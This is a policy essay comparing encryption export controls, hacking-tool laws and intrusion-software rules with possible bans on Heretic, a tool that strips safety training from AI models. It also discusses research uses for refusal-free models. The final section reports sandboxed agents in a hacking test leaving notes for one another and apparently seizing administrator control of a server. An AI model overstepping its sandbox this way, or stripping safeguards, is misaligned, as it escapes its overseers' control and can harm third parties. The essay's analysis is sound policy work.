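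Karn argued that export controls on his disk protected nobody, since the same code was available abroad from the book and the internet. Richey refused to weigh this argument or examine the actual injury to national security, because he regarded the danger from encryption as a foreign policy judgment for the president. Under that approach, the government hardly needs evidence that a restriction works. But Richey was a trial judge, so his ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the rules changed before an appeals court could settle the matter.

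### Bernstein, Junger and the new rules

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which regulates exports with both civilian and military uses. Encryption software was no longer officially a munition, but Commerce still treated it more strictly than other software. The department generally didn't control publicly available programs unless they encrypted data. Putting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out. Printed code remained exempt, although Commerce reserved the right to control pages that were easy to scan. Companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover users' keys.

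Daniel Bernstein began fighting the export rules as a doctoral student at Berkeley, when he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, the paper and a set of instructions in English, though it later dropped its objection to the paper. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, was the first to hold that source code was speech.

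In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, an appeals panel in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and that code keeps its protection as speech even though a computer can also run it. She held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, because it required people to get official permission before they could speak. American courts allow this only with strict safeguards, and the encryption rules had very few. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

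Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and she didn't choose a level of scrutiny. She objected to a licensing system that gave officials too much discretion, so the ruling leaves open whether Congress could ban some software outright.

In September 1999 the appeals court voted to rehear the case with more judges, and Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*. The government then changed the rules again, and the rehearing never took place. Patel ended the case in 2003 by ruling that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The withdrawn opinion isn't binding on any court, though it is the one people often have in mind when they cite *Bernstein* as the case that established that code is speech.

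*Junger v. Daley* is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In April 2000 an appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Martin, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

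Martin also accepted that national security can outweigh this protection. But he wrote that under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will materially reduce them, which is much more demanding than Richey's approach. Martin didn't apply the test himself. He sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules, so *Junger* never established whether the encryption controls were constitutional.

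Those rules, which had taken effect on 14 January 2000, let companies export most encryption products of any strength after a one-time review, and let anyone publish source code if they sent the government a copy or its web address. Karn let his own case lapse, writing that for practical purposes he had got everything he wanted. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notification requirement for public code that uses standard encryption methods. The programmers won mainly because the government changed its policy, perhaps partly to avoid losing in court.

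### Did the controls work?

The intelligence agencies never published a count of the messages they could read because of the controls, and they could hardly have done so without alerting their targets. In court filings, they explained what they feared would happen if encryption spread. Richey thought Karn couldn't seriously deny that foreign targets would have had more encryption products to choose from without the restriction. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone would have gained much from the extra products, just as a count of AI models stripped of safety training doesn't show that anyone gained much from them.

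The best independent assessment came from a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Most of the members had security clearances. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption and given the agencies time to adapt, but concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that the government gradually relax the controls but not abolish them, and make 56-bit products easy to export. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

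The committee also found that the controls had reduced security inside the United States. Making two versions of a product was expensive, so some companies sold the weak version to everybody. Software companies told the committee that they had a "considerable incentive" to keep their complaints private, because they depended on the officials who granted licences. Fletcher cited this as evidence that people were censoring themselves.

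Foreign competitors were meanwhile making their own encryption products, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 of them from 35 countries. The controls probably still delayed strong encryption for ordinary users abroad, because most of them used software from a few large American companies that had to comply. But a spy or drug trafficker who looked for strong encryption could find PGP.

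### The weak keys that stayed in use

Web servers and browsers kept supporting the weak export settings long after 2000, partly to communicate with old software. Researchers later found three ways to exploit those settings.

FREAK, which researchers disclosed in March 2015, let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick some browsers and servers into using a 512-bit key. Breaking that key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. Logjam, disclosed two months later, was a similar attack on a different method of setting up connections. DROWN followed in 2016. It decrypted connections that used modern encryption by exploiting servers that still accepted an obsolete 1995 protocol, including its 40-bit export settings.

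The researchers scanned the internet to see how many secure websites were vulnerable when they announced each attack.

| Attack | Share of sites with certificates that browsers trust | Share of the million most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam (2015) | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN (2016) | 22% | 25% |

A site could be vulnerable without being attacked, and there is little evidence that criminals used these methods widely. Export controls were also only one cause of the vulnerabilities. Software makers had had 15 years to remove the old settings, and DROWN also depended on other flaws in the 1995 protocol. But engineers had deliberately built weak encryption into these systems because of the controls, which were meant to make foreigners easier to spy on and left Americans exposed long after the government had dropped them.

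### Export rules for AI models

The Commerce Department first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, confirms that the rule was never enforced.

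Stripping tools also fall outside these controls because the regulations exclude most software that anyone can obtain freely. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to First Amendment values. Heretic is available to anyone on GitHub, so it almost certainly qualifies. To control it, Commerce would have to make a special exception for stripping tools, as it did for encryption in 1996. Even then, a programmer outside the United States could write a new tool, and a Chinese company would still be free to publish weights for people to strip.

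In June 2026 Commerce used a faster method to bar foreign nationals from two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence, without public rulemaking. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

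The government was reacting to a report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the test had found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Like the disagreement about stripped models, this one concerns how much someone gained by getting past the refusals.

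The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that people who use Fable over the internet never receive its weights or source code, and that Commerce had previously said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that rivals can acquire some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the regulations let companies give object code to foreigners inside the United States even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

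A legal technology company sued to overturn the order on 23 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce soon eased the restrictions for a list of approved organisations and lifted them from both models on 30 June. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Export law still gives officials much of the discretion that Fletcher criticised. They could use it to switch off a closed model within hours because one company controlled the servers, whereas no single company controls the machines that run Heretic.

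### Would a ban on publishing Heretic survive?

A court would first have to decide whether Heretic is speech. Its source code is very likely speech under both *Junger* and *Corley*. A programmer can read it to learn how the method works, and Weidmann could also argue that publishing it expresses his view that a few companies shouldn't decide what AI may discuss.

The government's best reply comes from Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented in *Bernstein*. He argued that most people who obtain encryption software want to use it, not discuss the code. His argument fit Snuffle poorly, because the program filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. It fits Heretic much better, because the tool is popular with people who don't understand how it works. Heretic would probably still have some protection as speech, but a court would be more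 willing to treat a ban as a restriction on what the program does.

In that case the court would apply intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, would apply if the ban targeted particular ideas. A ban that covered research papers or written explanations of how to remove refusals would therefore probably fail. A ban that covered R1 1776 might also fail, since Perplexity could argue that the government was punishing it for letting a model discuss Taiwan. First Amendment protection is less certain for a model's weights than for source code, because no person can read the weights. Vagle (2026) regards the question as unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment safeguards anyway.

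The form of the law also matters. If programmers needed an official's permission before publishing a stripping tool, they could challenge that requirement using Fletcher's reasoning, which isn't binding but may persuade other courts. Congress could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by setting clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and prompt court review. A law that punished publication afterward would avoid most of the prior restraint problem, though programmers could still challenge it if it was too vague about what was illegal.

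Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could easily show that preventing terrorism and serious cyberattacks is important, but it would have more trouble showing that banning the tool would help. Nobody has measured how much harm stripped models add, thousands are already in circulation, and some capable models rarely refuse requests even before stripping. If a court took Martin's words seriously, the government could lose on this point. The challengers could also propose measures that restrict less speech, such as punishing criminal use or regulating companies that sell access to stripped models.

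However, judges don't always require that much evidence. In *Corley*, the court upheld an order against one publisher even though the same code was available elsewhere. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about national security. A ban on tools that remove safety training would probably get similar deference if Congress held hearings, collected evidence and presented the ban as protection against mass-casualty weapons, but less if Congress seemed mainly concerned about offensive chatbot responses.

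A ban would probably survive a free-speech challenge if it covered only automated tools whose main effect is to remove listed safety refusals, exempted research and testing, and punished people only after publication. This prediction is tentative because no court has ruled on such a tool and the evidence that a ban would reduce harm is weak.

### Where encryption and stripping tools differ

The best reason to compare encryption software with tools that remove safety training is that both are easy to copy and have lawful uses, and programmers in other countries can write their own. A determined person could usually get strong encryption in the 1990s, just as one can now get a model with its safety training removed. The export controls worked best on large companies with products to sell, such as Netscape, and no comparable company makes tools that remove safety training.

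The comparison is less fair to a ban in other respects. Encryption protects the people who use it, and by the late 1990s online shopping and banking depended on it. The public would lose much less from a shortage of stripping tools, though security researchers would lose something. A ban also wouldn't require developers to weaken everyone's software, so it would be unlikely to cause anything like FREAK.

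Export controls were milder than a ban in that they never stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, and a programmer could lawfully give PGP to a neighbour. A domestic ban on publishing Heretic would stop Weidmann from sharing it with Americans too.

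## Exploit frameworks, hacking-tool offences and intrusion software controls

Software for breaking into computers is a closer precedent than encryption for tools that remove safety training. Criminals and defenders use the same programs, many are free, and their developers can't see how people use them. Governments have been trying to restrict this software for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured some of the effects of publishing it.

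### Metasploit and the argument over working exploits

In 2003 HD Moore, an American programmer, released Metasploit, a free framework that collects exploits for many flaws and gives them all the same controls. Before then, people who found exploit code on a mailing list often had to repair it, adapt it to their target and write the payload, the code that runs after the break-in. Metasploit supplied all of this in interchangeable parts. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Rapid7 gives away the basic version and sells another with more automation.

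Metasploit let people without specialist skills use exploits, roughly as Heretic has let them strip safety training from models. Companies now hire testers to attack their networks with Metasploit, and universities teach it, but criminals have kept using it too. In 2025 it ranked second among the security tools that Recorded Future tracks, with more than 10 percent of the servers used to control them.

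Researchers who publish working exploits argue that software companies used to ignore or deny flaws until somebody demonstrated them. A public exploit also lets administrators check whether a repair has worked and helps security companies write rules to detect the attack. Critics reply that most attackers couldn't write a reliable exploit themselves, and that many organisations take months to install a repair. Publication can both help attackers and speed up repairs, so the dispute is about how large each effect is.

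### Whether published exploits cause attacks

Most flaws never get a public exploit. Allen Householder and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied 75,807 flaws and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4 percent. According to *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), they searched Metasploit and a public archive called ExploitDB for the years 2013 to 2020. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study time until death, to measure time until an exploit was published. The method accounts for flaws that had no exploit when the study ended but might get one later. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) gives their median delay as two days and their mean as 91, so most of the exploits came out almost at once and some took many months.

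Householder's team measured only publication. The most detailed source on attacks is Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*. Kenna, which sold software for deciding which flaws to repair first, commissioned Cyentia to analyse data from Kenna's customers and from security devices around the world. The study covered 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of them, attackers used 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent fell into both groups. Attackers used about 20 percent of the flaws with public code and less than 3 percent of the others, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The first volume in the series, *Prioritization to Prediction*, put the ratio at seven to one.

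Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code also had almost 15 times as much recorded attack activity as those without it, and affected six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the difference in activity was nearly thirtyfold.

These ratios do not isolate the effect of publication. Easily exploited flaws in popular programs attract both researchers and criminals, and criminals would have attacked many of these flaws anyway. Researchers sometimes publish code because they have already noticed attacks. Published code also helps security companies write detection rules, so attacks on those flaws may be easier to count.

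The same problem affects the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which many companies use to decide which flaws to fix. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, designed it to estimate the chance that attackers would use a flaw within a year of its disclosure. The current version estimates the chance of use in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists public exploit code among its inputs, along with the software's vendor, the flaw's age and how often people mention the flaw online. Public code can be a good predictor of attacks without causing any of them.

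Comparing the same flaw before and after publication avoids part of the problem. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found in their first volume that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* describes an older study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, for 312 days on average. After the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

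But disclosure usually comes with a description of the flaw and often a patch (the software maker's fix), and a skilled attacker can work out an exploit from either. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research in which disclosures and patches both increased attacks in the short run. Half of all exploits come out within two weeks of the flaw's publication, so researchers have trouble separating the effect of published exploit code from the effect of the disclosure itself.

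Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute put the most weight on when exploit code is released. When it came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took 63 days to repair the flaw instead of 53. Their earlier volume, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), found that attackers were ahead of defenders for 12 of 15 months in such cases, compared with nine months overall. The analysts found no sign that early release speeds up repairs or detection, and concluded that it helps attackers.

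The analysts' figure of 98 days probably exaggerates the harm, because they measured time from the day the patch came out. If a company took three months longer to produce a patch, the attacks would appear three months earlier on that scale, even if the exploit code had made no difference. Slow repairs also make it more likely that somebody publishes exploit code before the patch. The analysts recommended that researchers wait until some time after the patch before releasing the details, but didn't ask for a ban on exploits.

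Published exploits probably increase attacks, though by much less than 15 times. A ban would still miss most of the problem, because about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no public code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* also describes the link between published exploits and attacks as loose, since many published exploits go unused and many attackers use unpublished code.

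The most relevant finding for Heretic is that attacks reached six times as many organisations when exploit code was public. Experts could already remove models' safety training before Heretic, so anyone who wants to restrict it has to show that an easy tool spreads misuse beyond experts. The exploit data give that argument some support, even if much of the difference comes from flaws that attackers would have favoured anyway. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found a similar pattern in 2014 when they compared flaws with similar features. A public demonstration helped predict attacks, but an exploit in a kit sold on criminal markets predicted them better, which suggests that convenience matters to criminals.

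### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021, hackers linked to the Chinese state were still breaking into Microsoft Exchange, a popular email server. Microsoft had released patches for the flaws at the start of the month, but many organisations had not installed them. On 10 March, a researcher named Nguyen Jang posted exploit code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took it down within hours because of the damage it could do, as Vice's *Researcher publishes code to exploit Microsoft Exchange vulnerabilities on GitHub* reported.

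Jang had left errors in the code on purpose, although Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) noted that it needed only slight changes to work. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, admitted that nobody can share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Other critics suspected GitHub of protecting its owner, Microsoft. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, replied that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' products too, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*.

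The removal had limited effect because copies stayed up on the rival site GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that GitHub had stopped defenders from studying the exploit while attackers carried on. But if attackers could still find the code on GitLab, defenders could too, so the removal probably inconvenienced both groups for a short time.

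GitHub then asked its users how it should handle similar cases. The resulting policy, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly allows dual-use security research. It forbids people to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malware to victims. If people are widely abusing a dual-use tool, GitHub may require visitors to log in to see it, and may remove it if that isn't enough. Techzine reported that GitHub described these measures as a last resort and promised to contact the project's owner.

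GitHub could probably still take down the Exchange exploit under this policy, because attacks were happening at the time. It's much harder to see how the policy would apply to Heretic, which GitHub has defended on the same grounds as other code with educational value. GitHub could observe a wave of attacks on email servers, but if people were using stripped models to plan crimes, it would have no comparable signal that abuse of Heretic had become widespread.

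### Making and supplying tools as a crime

The main international rule on hacking tools is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001. It requires members to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the person intends it to be used for one. The article excludes authorised testing. An official commentary on the treaty calls the emphasis on design a reasonable compromise that will usually leave out dual-use tools. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but they must still ban the sale and distribution of stolen passwords.

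Germany put the rule into section 202c of its criminal code in August 2007. The section punishes anyone who prepares a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit one. The upper house of parliament had warned that the wording was very broad. The government answered that the word "purpose" excluded ordinary security tools.

Security researchers didn't believe it, and some of them took tools off their websites or moved them abroad. Within weeks, the magazine *TecChannel* filed a criminal complaint against the government's own IT security agency for promoting the password-cracking program John the Ripper (Feil Rechtsanwälte, *Hacker-Paragraph*, 2007). The complaint looks like an attempt to embarrass the legislature.

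Three people challenged the section in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). One managed a company that tests clients' networks by attacking them. Another was a Berlin professor who gave students security tools and had heard that a few misused them. The third used Linux and worried that merely installing a common network scanner could be a crime. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which somebody uses it. It also doubted that the law would do much to keep tools from criminals, who could get them from abroad.

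In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the BVerfG dismissed all three complaints because the section didn't apply to what the complainants were doing. The section covers a program only if its developer intended it for hacking offences and that intention is outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or advertising. It isn't enough that a program is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The judges added that a wider reading would violate the constitution. The network tester sometimes obtained real malware from dubious internet forums, but the section didn't cover him either, because he used it only with his clients' permission and so wasn't preparing a crime.

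The decision reassured the industry by narrowing the offence. The following month, The Register (2009) argued that the law had frightened legitimate researchers without reducing the spread of hacking tools in Germany or elsewhere. This was a commentator's opinion, unsupported by figures, but the tools were certainly still easy to find.

Under the German court's reading, an offence of this type would probably not cover Heretic. Weidmann designed it to remove refusals, which is not in itself a crime. Using the stripped model later is a separate act, and the program isn't built for any particular kind of question. A legislature that wanted to copy section 202c would first have to outlaw stripping. It could then ban tools designed to strip models, but the novelist and the safety researcher would be committing the underlying offence unless the law exempted them.

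Britain chose a broader test in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008. It is a crime to supply a program intending that someone will use it for hacking, or "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The maximum sentence is two years. Critics such as Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, pointed out that anybody who publishes a good network tool knows that some users will be criminals. Prosecutors responded with guidance about which cases to pursue. The factors include whether a program has a legitimate market and whether its maker developed it solely for crime.

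In practice, British prosecutors have charged people who served criminals directly. Adam Mudd was a teenager when he started selling access to Titanium Stresser, a service that knocked websites offline. Customers used it for more than 1.7 million attacks. In 2017 a court sentenced Mudd to two years' detention, which judges later reduced to 21 months. Goncalo Esteves sold software that disguised malware and ran a site where malware writers could check whether antivirus programs would detect their work. He received two years in 2018. No British prosecutor seems to have charged anyone merely for publishing a general testing framework such as HD Moore's Metasploit.

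That restraint helps, but it comes from prosecutors, not from the statute. British security companies have long campaigned for a proper legal defence for researchers, mainly because of the act's separate ban on unauthorised access. A law against tools that strip safety training would put Weidmann in a difficult position if it used the British wording. Any one person who downloads Heretic may be unlikely to commit a serious crime, but with thousands of users, somebody very likely will. Whether he "believes" misuse is likely would depend on whether a court considered each user separately or all of them together.

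### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Export controls at first seemed able to stop the worst sales without restricting anyone at home. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 countries in 2013, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports under their own laws. They added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list in December 2013, after journalists and campaigners found that European companies, including FinFisher and Hacking Team, were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

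The wording covered the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. That exclusion was clever, because it meant a journalist with spyware on her phone wouldn't become an illegal exporter by taking a flight. But commercial exploit frameworks can fit the description of the controlled systems, and a detailed explanation of how an exploit works can count as controlled technology. A researcher in Berlin who wanted to warn a company in California about a flaw might therefore need an export licence to send the warning.

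In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a strict American version of the control. Companies would have needed a licence to export covered products anywhere except Canada, and Commerce would normally have refused licences for products that could exploit zero-day flaws, which are flaws with no patch. The free version of Metasploit would probably have been exempt, because export rules generally exclude published software, but Rapid7's commercial version would not. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to keep finding and fixing flaws.

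Commerce received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and announced in July that it would withdraw the proposal and write another. By then the control was already affecting people in countries that had adopted it. Grant Willcox, a student at a British university, left exploit details out of the published version of his dissertation, partly because of the export rules. HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because it found the rules too hard to comply with. At such contests, researchers show companies how to break into their products so that the companies can repair them, work the drafters had not meant to discourage.

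The United States then asked the other members for changes. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt information exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the control on software that operates intrusion software, so that it covered command and control. Commerce issued a new American rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. It lets companies export most security products without a licence, but generally requires one for sales to the governments of countries that raise security concerns, such as China and Russia.

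The export control on intrusion software has had some success against spyware companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export permission in 2016, after a hacker published the company's internal emails. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But licensing helps only when the government that grants the licence wants to refuse. Italy had willingly let Hacking Team export before the leak, and NSO Group, which became the most notorious spyware company, sold its products with permission from Israel, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

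Eight years passed between the first definition and a rule that American companies could accept. The members had defined the dangerous software in technical terms, and their definition also covered software that defenders use. They solved much of the problem by exempting defensive uses. A technical definition of "software that reduces refusals" would likewise cover ordinary retraining libraries, so a law on tools that remove safety training could start with similar exemptions and save several years.

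### Taking Cobalt Strike back from criminals

Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, is the best test of whether anyone can take a popular tool away from criminals. It imitates an intruder who is already inside a company's network, so testers can find out how far a real one would get. Its owner, Fortra, vets customers before selling it. Criminals use cracked copies, which are older versions with the licence checks removed. By 2023 investigators had linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023).

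Fortra's vetting of Cobalt Strike buyers had failed because one leaked copy was enough to get around it. The tool's high price and background check evidently did little to deter criminals. In 2020, when Metasploit had been free for 17 years, Recorded Future still found more control servers for Cobalt Strike (1,441) than for Metasploit (1,122), according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

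On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health industry group to have internet providers take the servers behind the cracked copies offline. Their case relied partly on copyright, because the criminals were using altered versions of Fortra's and Microsoft's code. In June 2024 the British police led a larger effort called Operation Morpheus. The National Crime Agency said the operation targeted 690 copies at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

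In early 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Its announcement, *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, gives neither the starting number nor the counting method. Fortra has a commercial interest in showing that criminals no longer favour its product.

Independent trackers have found a smaller decline. They count the servers that control Cobalt Strike, and can't always tell a criminal's server from a paying customer's. Cobalt Strike accounted for about two-thirds of the tool servers Recorded Future detected in 2024, and more than half in 2025. Recorded Future attributed the change to a slight fall in Cobalt Strike detections and to having started tracking more tools. If four-fifths of the criminal copies had disappeared by early 2025, detections would probably have fallen further, unless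 most of the remaining servers belonged to licensed testers.

Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is more encouraging for Fortra. Bridewell, a British security company, counted 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, down at least a third from more than 6,000 the year before. However, another passage in the report gives more than 6,000 for 2025 as well, so part of the fall could come from the way Bridewell counted.

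An obvious objection to any such campaign is that criminals will just change tools, and some did. Bridewell reports that the share of Sliver, a free alternative, rose from about 15 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025, mostly because there were fewer servers for Cobalt Strike and other tools. Bridewell tracked more than 15,000 servers for all such tools in 2024, so Sliver had roughly 2,250. In 2025, Sliver had 2,381 of 10,272.

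Some attackers also switched for reasons unrelated to the courts. Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) described attackers who were already using Sliver seven months before the court order because defenders had become good at detecting Cobalt Strike. Brute Ratel, another expected replacement, stayed rare for a while. Sophos' *The Phantom Menace* reported fewer than 20 detections among Sophos customers between September 2022 and March 2023, although a pirated copy was circulating. Several ransomware groups have adopted a newer tool, AdaptixC2, which overtook Brute Ratel in Bridewell's figures in the last three months of 2025.

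The campaign probably reduced criminal use of Cobalt Strike, though by less than 80 percent, and criminals seem to have replaced it more slowly than a sceptic would have guessed, because people get used to a tool. This modestly supports the case for restricting Heretic, since it suggests that a restriction can be useful even when substitutes exist.

But the method depended on two conditions that don't hold for Heretic. Cobalt Strike needs a server on the internet, which investigators can find and a provider can switch off, while Heretic and the models it produces can run on a home computer without a connection. Fortra also owned Cobalt Strike and wanted the criminals to stop using it, whereas Weidmann wrote Heretic and gives it away. The method would work better against a company that sells access to a stripped model from its own servers.

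### Where the comparison breaks down

In computer security, permission separates most legitimate work from crime. A tester and a criminal may run the same exploit against the same company, but the tester has a contract. The German court could protect the man with the malware because his clients had agreed to the attack. Nobody can give that kind of permission for removing a model's safety training. The person who does it changes a copy on his own machine, often under a licence that lets him modify it, and any eventual victim has no connection with the model. A law could appoint an official to grant permission, but the official would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

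Once an exploit is public, security companies can also update their products to detect it on a client's network, which is partly why Cobalt Strike lost its appeal. A model stripped of its safety training never has to connect to the victim's network. The victim may receive a phishing email that the model wrote, but it will look much like any other phishing email.

The largest difference is that people can repair software. Publishing an exploit does harm at first, but it also shows people what to fix, and the exploit becomes less useful as they fix it. In Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's data, organisations had fixed half of their vulnerable installations after roughly 100 days. The developer of an open-weight model can make its next release harder to strip, but can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Llama 3.3 will be as easy to strip in ten years as it is now,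 although by then few people will want to use it for difficult tasks.

This removes one of the main arguments for publishing. Moore could say that a Metasploit module would push a company to protect its existing customers, but Weidmann can claim at most that Heretic pushes developers to be more careful with future models. It also rules out the security industry's eventual compromise, in which researchers tell the software maker first and publish after the patch. With released weights there is no patch to wait for, so a rule delaying the publication of stripping tools would have no natural end date.

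## Research and defence that need models without refusals

Tools that strip safety training don't lead to fixes the way published exploits do, but some people still have good reasons to use a model that doesn't refuse. How much a restriction would hinder them depends on whether they could get the same answers from another model and how much lawful work they would give up for fear of breaking the law.

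### Who has a legitimate use

Before developers publish a model's weights, they need to know the worst that people could do with it. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate this for GPT-OSS in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They retrained the model to stop refusing and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the company's decision to publish. OpenAI has its own training software and doesn't need Heretic, but a law against removing safety training would have covered this test.

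Outside evaluators also need models without refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. SaferAI could not finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because of refusals. A developer may give a government institute a version with fewer safeguards, but a small nonprofit has less influence.

Researchers who study how refusals work need a model's weights, and often need to compare the model before and after its refusals are removed. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. They also write that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removal more laborious. Someone has to attempt the removal to find out how much work it takes.

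Security teams want models that will examine malware or write an exploit to check that a fix works. Content moderators could use a model without refusals to write scam messages or extremist propaganda and see whether their filters catch them. In many countries, they couldn't lawfully generate child sexual abuse material for this purpose. Samuel Hunter suggested that police trainers might use such a model to simulate an attack.

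Some of these people could do their work without a stripped model. A moderator can probably get a convincing scam message from an ordinary open-weight model, since such models already answer many harmful requests. But a researcher who compares a model before and after stripping needs the stripped version.

### How a test of hacking ability became a real attack

In July 2026 a company testing models with reduced refusals accidentally attacked another company, which then needed a model that wouldn't refuse to help it defend itself.

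OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test has 898 problems based on real software flaws, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A model receives a known flaw and has to write code that exploits it. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability.

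The models ran in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access. They could fetch software packages only through a server running Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report describes several early warnings. In May, agents (models that use tools to work through a task on their own) began leaving notes for one another on that server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided there was no need to stop it. The server went down a week later, and OpenAI discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. The company blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

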